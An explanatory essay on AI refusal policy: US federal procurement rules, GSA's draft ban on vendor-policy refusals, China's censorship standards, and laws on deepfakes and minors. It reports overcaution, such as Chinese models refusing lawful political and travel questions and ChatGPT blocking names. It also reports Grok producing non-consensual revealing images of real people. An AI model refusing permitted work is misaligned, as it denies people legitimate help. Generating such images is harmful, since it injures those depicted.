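President Trump turned complaints about politically slanted chatbots into federal purchasing policy on July 23, 2025, when he signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Over the next 15 months, his administration issued guidance on the order and wrote three versions of an accompanying contract clause. One draft would also have barred AI systems from refusing government requests on the basis of a vendor's own policies, but that ban never took effect.

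### Executive Order 14319

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319* (2025) directs the heads of federal agencies to buy only large language models that developers built in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking** means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
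- **Ideological neutrality** means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user asks for such a judgment or can readily find out about it.

The order binds agencies, not AI companies, so a company that sells nothing to the government can ignore it. Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private marketplace.

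Vendors face a penalty only through their contracts. Each new contract must require the model to comply with the principles. If an agency ends the contract because the vendor breached that term and did not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the vendor pays the cost of decommissioning the model. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a citizen who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot cannot sue under it.

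The rule on ideological judgments is milder than the order's title suggests, and is closer to a disclosure rule than a ban. Trump told the budget office to let vendors meet it by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so a developer can build in a contested judgment as long as it does so openly.

### What memo M-26-04 asks vendors to disclose

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and purchasing, issued its guidance on December 11, 2025, as memo M-26-04 from its director. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and create a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles.

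Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to complain about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

An agency may ask for more information if it thinks its planned use requires it. This can include system prompts, the types of output that safety filters restrict, changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding model weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training.

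The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. Where practicable, agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts before extending them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Her first criticism is well founded, because everything on the compulsory list comes from the vendor and no agency has to test a model itself. If a model wrote essays for one party and refused them for the other, the compulsory documents would show this only if the vendor had looked for it and chosen to report it. The vendor also designs and runs the optional bias tests.

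Trump had told the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive, which gave Vought a reason for this restraint. A detailed federal test of political bias would also give officials more influence over what models write. Asking for documents is less intrusive, but an agency learns less from it.

Not all agencies finished their instructions by the deadline. The Department of Energy issued its acquisition letter on the memo on May 8, eight weeks late (DOE, 2026).

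### Whether the order and the memo cover refusals

Neither document requires a model to answer anything. The truth-seeking principle covers what a model writes in response to a factual question, and a model that declines to answer has written nothing false. A chatbot that refused all political questions, regardless of which side they favoured, would probably comply with both principles.

The Trump administration regards one-sided refusals as ideological bias. Trump's order opens with three examples of biased AI, one of which is a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races. This is effectively a paired prompt, in which the same request is made about different groups. The other two examples are slanted outputs: pictures that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and a model's claim that a user should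 not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order also lists the "suppression" of facts about race or sex as a form of DEI, and suppression could include refusing to state those facts.

The order therefore plausibly covers viewpoint-based refusals but not harm-based refusals that a vendor applies evenly. Enforcing it would still be difficult because the examples explain the order's purpose but impose no duty, and the rule on built-in judgments applies only to intentional ones. An agency that found a model refusing one side more often would have to prove intent or argue that the model was "manipulating" its answers regardless of intent.

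The memo addresses refusals only through its optional disclosure items. An agency could learn from these which subjects a filter blocks, or that a company had adapted its model to a foreign speech law. The items would not cover refusals that nobody planned, such as when a model defers to Thailand's lèse-majesté law without having been designed to.

### The clause that banned refusals

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for other agencies. On March 6, 2026, it released a draft clause for its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts that agencies order from. Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic.

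GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use a vendor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under that licence, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or AI supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require retraining a model or altering its weights. The clause would also have taken precedence over any conflicting policies or commercial terms.

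GSA did not define "discretionary policies". The natural reading is rules that a company chose for itself rather than rules imposed by law. On that reading, a model could still refuse a request when a child-protection statute required it to, but not when the only basis was a usage policy, however good the reason.

| Source of the refusal | Effect of the March draft |
|---|---|
| Usage policy or terms of service | Overridden where they conflict with the clause |
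| System prompt | Vendor would have to remove instructions to decline for its own policy reasons |
| Filter on prompts or answers | Vendor would have to switch it off where it enforces the vendor's own policy |
| Fine-tuning and human feedback | Exempt, because changing the result would mean retraining |
| Choice of training data | Exempt for the same reason |

In *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn reads the draft in much the same way. It thinks GSA was targeting refusals added when a model is in use, not the base model's behavior, but warns that the practical distinction "may be thin".

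That warning is well founded because a model may have learned in training to refuse the same requests that its filter blocks, so switching off the filter might change little. The Oversight Board saw many refusals even with the optional filters off. A vendor can weaken a trained refusal without changing the weights by instructing the model to help in a system prompt. GSA left open whether the vendor would have to do so.

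The exemption would also have given vendors an incentive to move restrictions from filters into training, where the clause would not apply. That would have been worse for the government, because a customer can inspect or adjust a filter more easily than trained behavior.

Evasive answers were another gap. If a model responded to a request for analysis with a vague survey of opinion, its vendor could argue that the model had not refused because it had produced an output.

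The same GSA draft also required contractors to report any change that materially weakened a system's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints affecting lawful use, within seven days of identifying the change. Vendors would have had to work out which constraints the government wanted to keep and which counted as forbidden discretion.

### Three requests under the March draft

Suppose a press officer at a federal agency asks a model for a speech urging voters to reject the opposition party, and the vendor's system prompt forbids campaign material. The Hatch Act bars most federal employees from campaigning on duty, so the speech probably does not serve a lawful government purpose. The licence would then not cover the request, and the vendor could keep its instruction.

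The outcome changes if the press officer wants a speech defending the administration's tariffs. Explaining policy is ordinary government work, so the vendor would have to remove any instruction that blocked the speech. But the draft also required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to keep the system neutral and nonpartisan, and GSA left out the exception in Trump's order for judgments that a user asks for. A cautious contractor might have wondered whether the speech it could not block would count against it as partisan output. The better reading is that a contractor does not encode a judgment by letting a user request one, but including the exception would have removed the doubt.

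Suppose a law-enforcement agency uploads licence-plate records and social media posts and asks for a list of people who regularly attend protests. The vendor's usage policy bans this kind of surveillance. Whether the analysis is lawful may depend on how the agency obtained the records and what it plans to do with the list, and a court might not settle that for years. The draft gave the vendor no right to block the work in the meantime. The vendor would have to disable any filter that did so, though refusals the model had learned in training could remain.

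The clause would have mattered most for this request. The people on the list have no say in the contract and may never learn that the list exists, so they would struggle to challenge it. A vendor's refusal is an imperfect check on the agency, because nobody elected the vendor, but unlike most lawsuits, it comes before the harm.

Finally, a scientist at a federal laboratory asks how to make a strain of influenza spread more easily, in order to test a vaccine. American law bans biological weapons but allows protective research, so the purpose could well be lawful. Unless a law required the vendor's biology filter, the draft would treat it as a discretionary policy and require the vendor to switch it off for the agency. The draft had no exception for catastrophic risks.

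The scientist's complaint about such filters is fair, since they can also block harmless questions. But anyone who steals the scientist's login also gets the unfiltered model. A vendor would normally want to vet the people who get this kind of access, but under the draft, the government would have decided which of its staff and contractors could use the system.

An agency and a contractor could have agreed to change the ban on refusals for a particular order, but not the neutrality duties. Such an agreement might have let the contractor keep the biology filter.

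The test in all three cases is whether the purpose is lawful and whether the vendor chose the rule, regardless of the reason for the rule. The same term would have covered both a ban on weapon recipes that applies to everyone and a refusal to write for one political party, although Trump's order had objected only to the second kind of refusal.

### The government's case and the objections

Officials, unlike software companies, answer to voters, Congress and the courts for what their agencies do. The government can therefore reasonably object to a supplier having a veto over lawful activity. A department would not accept a word processor that blocked users from typing certain letters. Unpredictable refusals also make a tool hard to rely on, and a contract term limited to government use does not affect the chatbots the public uses. According to Alston Privacy, GSA officials said at a listening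 session in July 2026 that they wanted a clause that protected the public's data and let agencies adopt AI quickly and with confidence.

The comparison with a word processor is limited because an AI company's product writes the text and does the analysis. The company may also know that its model is unreliable at a legal task. "Lawful" is a low standard for a new technology because legislators often have not yet considered what it can do.

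Contractors objected mainly that GSA was holding them responsible for things they could not control. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would certify that its AI supplier obeyed the whole clause, although its only agreement with that supplier is a click-through one that it cannot negotiate. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (CGP, 2026) warned that the draft could cover AI that a contractor used only incidentally, which would leave the government with fewer willing vendors and higher prices.

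Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that the civil-liberties groups Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Center for Democracy & Technology, Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn sent GSA a joint letter naming the "unbiased AI principles" as a key concern. They worry that rules against bias give officials leverage over what a model writes, which resembles the House Republicans' complaint about the Biden administration.

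### From the March draft to the clause now in force

GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA postponed its AI clause in March and extended the comment period to April 3. GSA published a new draft in the Federal Register on June 17.

That draft dropped the ban on refusals, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). It also replaced the licence for any lawful purpose with one limited to the work described in the contract and to the product's commercially available features. A vendor whose commercial product included a safety filter could presumably have supplied it with the filter on.

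The June neutrality duty was stricter and would have required contractors to "ensure" compliance, not just make commercial efforts. GSA removed its reference to DEI but listed ways a model might acquire an ideological slant, including through the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. The March ban on refusals had not covered training, but the June neutrality duty did. A one-sided refusal learned in training could therefore have put a contractor in breach, though an even-handed one probably would not have. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to document cases where models declined government-related queries, as evidence of technical limits.

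Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points out that the March draft had no period in which to fix a problem, no limit on liability for decommissioning and no duty on the government to explain its decision. Trump's order had required such a period, so the March draft was harsher than the policy it was implementing. The June draft added all three procedural protections for contractors.

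Both drafts let the government run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Such tests would partly address Hickok's complaint about self-evaluation. But GSA did not have to publish its methods, so outsiders would have had no way to tell whether the tests were politically neutral. Under the June draft, GSA had to reveal the methods to a contractor only when it relied on them to take action over bias.

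The June draft drew more than 75 comments. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the data company Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that the rule would exclude publishers of open models, who may have no relationship with the government and could not meet its terms. The rule would affect these publishers because its requirements applied to the whole supply chain, including companies that had not signed the government's contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026).

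Trade associations raised similar points. The coalition that had commented in April told GSA that contractors who supply someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality. BSA, which represents software companies, called implementing the principles "infeasible". The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) welcomed the narrower licence but asked for a clearer scope and a phased timetable.

GSA released the final text at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA had removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and most references to the "unbiased AI principles".

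| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on refusals under vendor policies | Yes | No | None reported |
| Duty on bias or accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality and truthfulness | "Ensure" both | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government tests for ideological content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on decommissioning costs | None | Percentage set by the contracting officer | 25% of the order |

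The final wording may still affect some refusals. Trump's order requires a model to be truthful "in responding" to factual questions, while GSA's clause requires the contractor to use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model "to respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". Read literally, GSA's clause creates a weak duty to answer, which a contractor might not meet if its model refused to say where Gaza is.

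GSA may have meant only that answers should be factual, which is how Will paraphrases the sentence. Even read literally, the sentence doesn't seem to cover a speech, which is neither factual information nor analysis, and "reasonable efforts" leaves room for a filter against biological misuse. The surveillance request is harder to classify because it does ask for analysis.

Will reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version would do much less harm than the earlier ones but still left officials some room to coerce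 vendors.

Their caution is reasonable. The government can suspend a model at any time, and the June draft's wording tying suspension to unresolved performance problems is gone. Contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request. Trump's order and Vought's memo still bind agencies, whatever GSA leaves out of its own clause.

The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a class deviation, a departure from GSA's regulations that serves as policy until the agency rescinds it or adopts a formal rule. It overrides a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service, and GSA planned to add it to the Schedule contracts on November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Because the clause is not reported to ban refusals, its precedence over vendor terms probably matters less to a vendor's safety rules than it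 did in March. As of late November, formal rulemaking was still to come, according to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

### The White House's proposals to Congress

In March 2026, the same month GSA proposed its ban on refusals, the administration asked Congress to stop the government from dictating AI content. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) recommends a law to prevent federal officials from coercing AI providers "to ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas". It also recommends a way for Americans to seek redress when an agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or dictate the information the platform provides. Hageman's bill has a similar aim.

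The word "compel" covers pressure to produce content as well as pressure to suppress it, and GSA's March draft would have compelled outputs. The administration could reply that setting conditions for a purchase is not coercion, since the vendor can decline the sale. That reply is fair for a small contract but weaker when the customer is the federal government and the vendor sells much the same model to everyone, because a change made to keep federal business may then reach every user.

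The recommendation also applies only to "partisan or ideological agendas". The administration presents its own order as a defence of neutrality, but a critic could call the order an ideological agenda because it names DEI as the dogma to avoid and no dogma of the right. The proposed law would leave a court to decide which view is right.

The framework consists of recommendations that bind nobody unless Congress acts on them. The federal rules on political bias described above all come from the executive branch, so a later president could withdraw them without a vote in Congress. The accord that Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026 covered the safety of frontier models and did not displace the order. When Tillipman commented on GSA's clause in October, the order's requirement still limited how far the agency could go.

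The White House recommends that Congress require AI services likely to attract minors to have features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. In practice, these features would include refusing some requests. The recommendation is compatible with the proposals on speech, which concern partisan and ideological pressure. The White House also warns Congress against "ambiguous standards about permissible content" and, like FIRE, objects to open-ended liability.

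The framework would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but it would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children, including against AI-generated material. States could also set their own rules for the AI they buy, so a state could require its vendors' chatbots to refuse requests that federal agencies want answered.

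## Laws that require models to refuse

GSA's abandoned clause would have penalised vendors whose models refused, but some laws penalise companies for the text or images their models produce. China has the broadest rules of this kind, which treat criticism of the state as one of many safety risks, while democracies have mostly passed laws that each address a single harm.

### China's Interim Measures

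The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023, and are still in force. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A model that a company or university develops but does not offer to the public there is exempt.

Article 4 requires these services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same paragraph also prohibits terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Later paragraphs cover discrimination, copyright, health and privacy.

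Many of these duties would be unremarkable in a democracy. But the article treats harm to a person and harm to the government's reputation alike, and a company that wants to launch a chatbot has to accept both bans. The ban on harming the nation's image is also one-sided, because praise of the government can't violate it.

Officials leave most of the enforcement to companies. A provider is legally responsible for its model's output as if it had produced the content itself. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. It must also report users who break the law and act against them, up to cutting off their service.

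Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Penalties come mainly from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service.

### Quotas for refusing and for answering

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 1, 2025, sets tests for these duties. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. It lists 31 risks. The first is incitement to subvert state power, and others include age discrimination, copyright infringement and defamation. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must contain none of these risks.

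An appendix suggests how companies should prepare for an assessment:

- They should keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. Each of the eight risks under "socialist core values" needs at least 200 keywords, while each type of discrimination needs only 100.
- They should write at least 500 questions that the model must refuse.
- They should write at least 500 more that it must not refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs".

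The third item reflects a rule in the main text of China's standard. A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and it must answer all others.

But a model can fulfill a duty to answer without informing the user. A reply about China's political system still has to avoid harming the national image, and under the standard, companies should also bring outputs closer to "mainstream perception". The safest way to do all of this is to repeat the official account. By April 2025, DeepSeek had already switched from refusing questions about Taiwan to repeating the official account.

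The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think it is unclear how far the government can enforce the stricter parts, because competition among Chinese AI companies is so fierce.

### Chinese models compared with American ones

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. For most models, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations. They counted a short reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

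When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 2, refused more than 2.8% of the time.

Pan and Xu also looked for answers that left out the essential facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they scored. BaiChuan and ChatGLM did so about 8% of the time, so this was not a general weakness of Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. An answer like that could result from suppression, or from a model making up facts about someone who rarely appears in its training data.

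Pan and Xu tested two innocent explanations for the gap in refusals. If Chinese training data were the cause, the Chinese models should refuse much less in English. They did refuse less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the cause were weaker technology or different customers, the gap should also appear on milder questions, but it shrank considerably on the 30 questions they classed as less sensitive.

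This makes deliberate restriction the most likely main cause, but the second test has a weakness. Decades of censorship have removed material on sensitive subjects from the Chinese web, so a model might have less information about those subjects than about others. Pan and Xu's list of refusal phrases includes "I do not know", so some of the refusals they counted could be due to missing information.

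ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in the study from before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused least. That fits the theory that the rules increased refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model and came from a university. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish causation.

The regulator has supplied more direct evidence. In a report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, it credited companies with more accurate blocking of "politically sensitive and pornographic content". A government that makes companies block political content and publicly reports their progress is practising state censorship, even in the narrow sense. The filters also blocked pornography, so a company could truthfully describe them as safety measures.

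### Sexual images made without consent

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok edited pictures of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less, and posted the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and regulators in the UK, the European Union and California opened investigations. X first limited the tool to paying users, then announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing.

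An earlier version of Grok had refused none of the prompts in the Future of Free Speech's 2025 test. Those prompts concerned public controversies, so xAI could have blocked every request to undress someone in a picture without lowering Grok's score. The case for harm-based refusal is also strong here because the pictures injure an identifiable person, they rarely express an opinion, and removing them later does limited good when other users have already copied them.

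The main federal law on such images, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the image is a photograph or AI-generated. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms that host users' posts must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't. The criminal provisions took effect in May 2025 and the removal duty in May 2026.

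The Act covers publishing an image, not generating one, so it does not directly require a model to refuse anything. It also defines intimate images by nudity or sexual conduct, so many of Grok's bikini pictures would fall outside it. California's AB 621, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, strengthens enforcement against the "nudify" apps themselves, according to CC News' *Governor Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation* (2025). It took effect in January 2026.

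Free-speech groups have objected mainly to the federal removal duty. Platforms risk a penalty for leaving up an unlawful image, but the Act protects them if they remove a lawful one in good faith. A politician could exploit this to have satire removed, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he intended to use the law for himself.

Supporters can reply that a slower procedure would be almost useless to victims, and that anyone requesting removal must sign the request and state in good faith that the image is non-consensual. That reply seems sufficient for nude images of private people but is weaker for political satire, and a penalty for knowingly false requests would have been a sensible addition.

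### Chatbots used by minors

California became the first state to regulate companion chatbots, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the operator must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

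A stricter law, SB 1119, will replace the provisions on minors. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Its main duties begin on July 1, 2027.

The law applies to chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer-service bots and some other types. SB 243 uses the same definition, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warned that companies might not know whether it covers their general-purpose products.

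The enacted text, which appears on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from doing 14 things with a child. They include:

- encouraging self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating or harm to others
- engaging in obscene material or producing sexual deepfakes
- expressing romantic interest in the child
- trying to diagnose or treat a health problem, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device
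- using excessive flattery or encouraging emotional reliance
- claiming to be conscious or human.

A chatbot can still give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. Public prosecutors, children who suffer actual harm and those children's parents can sue to enforce the law, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026).

Nearly all of these restrictions are based on harm and apply whatever the child's politics. The rule on consciousness is unusual because it restricts one side of a philosophical question. A chatbot may tell a child that it isn't conscious but not that it is. The rule still seems defensible as protection against manipulation, since a lonely child may find it harder to leave a companion that claims to have feelings.

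The strongest free-speech objection is that the law could restrict adults. An operator that does not determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone. An adult could then lose access to romantic role-play and face a default limit of two hours a day. The law's defenders can answer that operators could instead use the age brackets that another California law will require operating systems and app stores to supply. That answer works only if the age brackets are accurate and adults are willing to share them.

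Critics can also object to vague terms such as "excessive praise". The phrase "reasonable measures" helps address this objection because one bad answer does not automatically break the law. AB 1064, an earlier bill whose provisions Adam's Law builds on, lacked that protection. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviors.

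California's AB 1064 might have led a cautious company to exclude minors altogether, because almost any chatbot can give a harmful answer if a user pushes hard enough. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2025, objecting in his veto message to "such broad restrictions."

Adam's Law passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version, but OpenAI supported the final law. OpenAI's support suggests the duties are workable, at least for a company that can easily afford the required audits.

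Google, Meta and TikTok are suing to block a different law that Newsom signed the same day, a ban on addictive feeds for users under 16 that is due to take effect on January 1, 2027 (Ortutay, 2026, *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*). They rely on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from liability for what third parties post. TikTok likens its feed to a bookstore's selection of books. An AI company could compare its chatbot's answers to an author's writing, but it would struggle to use that comparison to defend a chatbot that encouraged a child's suicide.

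### Election deepfakes, hate speech and defamation

Laws against election deepfakes are harder to defend because the speech they restrict is political. California passed two in 2024. One barred distributing deceptive AI-generated material about candidates near an election, and the other required large platforms to block or label such material. A federal judge struck down both in August 2025, the first under the First Amendment and the second under Section 230. One challenger had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video that imitated her voice.

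Defenders of these laws argue that a convincing fake released just before a vote can mislead voters before anyone corrects it. That danger is real, but a model can't determine whether a user who requests an imitation of a candidate's voice will present it as a joke or as a genuine recording. The Future of Free Speech describes the remaining American rules as a patchwork of state measures.

In other democracies, older laws on hate speech and defamation put more pressure on AI companies. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues rated how well six jurisdictions protect speech in generative AI. The United States scored 93.8%, the EU 91.3%, Brazil 85.8%, South Korea 70.0%, India 58.5% and China 12.0%. The scores reflect the judgment of a group that campaigns for free expression, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gap of more than 46 points between India and China.

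The group criticises the EU for broad hate-speech rules and South Korea for applying defamation law strictly, including to AI-generated content. In South Korea, even a true statement can be criminal defamation if it doesn't serve the public interest, so a chatbot that accurately summarised allegations against a businessman could create legal risk. The country's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. India had no dedicated AI law when the group published its report in October 2025, and relied on existing legislation that the group thought could lead to the removal of lawful speech.

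A company that offers one model worldwide can handle these differences by adjusting the model for each country, which is expensive and depends on knowing where users are, or by applying the strictest country's rule to everyone.

### Europe's duty to reduce systemic risk

The EU's AI Act takes a more general approach, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The duty applies to models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer that breaches the duty can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026.

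The Act lets each developer decide how to reduce systemic risk and does not list requests that a model must decline. It defines systemic risk to include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues object that the concept is poorly defined. Their concern is reasonable, because an official who disliked a chatbot's answers on immigration could call them a risk to society.

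The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The first three have little to do with political opinion. Manipulation is more closely related, since a persuasive essay and a manipulative one can look alike. The code also does not change the AI Act's wider definition of systemic risk.

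### Why vague duties lead to extra refusals

Vague laws can lead companies to refuse more questions. Suppose a company earns one cent by answering a question and would pay $1,000 if the answer broke the law. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is below 0.01/1,000, or one in 100,000. With a clear rule, the company can be confident that most questions fall below that threshold, but with a rule against "harming the nation's image", it can't be sure about many of them, so refusing is cheaper.

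In practice the incentive to refuse is usually weaker. Most unlawful answers never lead to a penalty, and only users who have suffered an injury can sue under SB 243. Refusals also drive users away.

There is some evidence of excessive refusals in China. Pan and Xu report one example, in which DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. In a broader experiment by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models refused 24% of requests about lawful politics in a foreign democracy. China's own standard requires 500 questions that models must not refuse, which suggests that excessive refusals were a problem.

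The clearest example in democracies involves defamation. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response when it was about to write certain names. These included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been to prison for bribery, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had invented a sexual harassment allegation. Defamation law requires a company not to spread damaging falsehoods about Hood, but the block also stopped ChatGPT from stating true facts about him or anyone else with his name. OpenAI did not fully explain the blocks, so the link to legal complaints is an inference, though a strong one.

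Wider evidence from democracies is lacking. Refusals fell between the Future of Free Speech's 2024 and 2025 tests, whereas they would probably have risen if legal risk were making chatbots steadily more cautious. But both tests took place before SB 243, the federal removal duty and the European Commission's power to fine AI developers took effect.

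## How AI companies have changed their models under pressure

Fines and lawsuits give an AI company reasons to refuse requests, but refusals drive away users and government buyers and draw criticism. Since early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have all changed their models or policies with the stated aim of refusing less, treating political views more fairly, or both. Political pressure is one of several possible causes, which a simple formula helps to separate.

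### Weighing a harmful answer against a needless refusal

Suppose a company receives many similar requests and can't tell which users would misuse the answer. Let p be the chance that a given user would misuse it, H the cost of that misuse to the company, and V the cost to the company of refusing a legitimate user. Answering costs p × H on average, and refusing costs (1 − p) × V. The company therefore does better to refuse when

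p × H > (1 − p) × V

| Request | p | H | V | Cost of answering | Cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contentious | 0.02 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.98 | Refuse |
| Contentious, after criticism or lost contracts | 0.02 | 100 | 3 | 2 | 2.94 | Answer |
| Rarely misused but potentially catastrophic | 0.001 | 10,000 | 3 | 10 | About 3 | Refuse |

The numbers are illustrative. The requests in the first two rows are equally risky, and the company answers the second only because refusing has become more harmful to it. In the third row, V would have to rise above 10 before answering became the better choice for the company. Criticism could therefore lead a company to loosen its limits on political essays without affecting its filters against weapons research.

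Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that the model refused 2.1% of political test prompts without a system prompt, down from 5.1% for its predecessor. But Anthropic kept cybersecurity filters that it admits still block some harmless uses.

Refusals can also fall while H and V stay the same. Suppose better training lets the company split the requests in the first row into two groups. One group contains 90% of the requests and has a misuse rate of 0.001, while the other 10% have a rate of 0.191, so the average is still 0.02. For the larger group, the expected loss is now 0.1 from answering and about 1 from refusing. The company can therefore answer 90% of the requests it used to refuse, without any pressure to do so.

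In the formula, H is the cost to the company, which may be small even when the harm to a victim is large, especially if the victim can't sue. The formula also assumes that a refusal prevents the misuse, although the user may find the same information elsewhere. It leaves out the options between answering and refusing, such as giving a partial answer or limiting access to vetted users.

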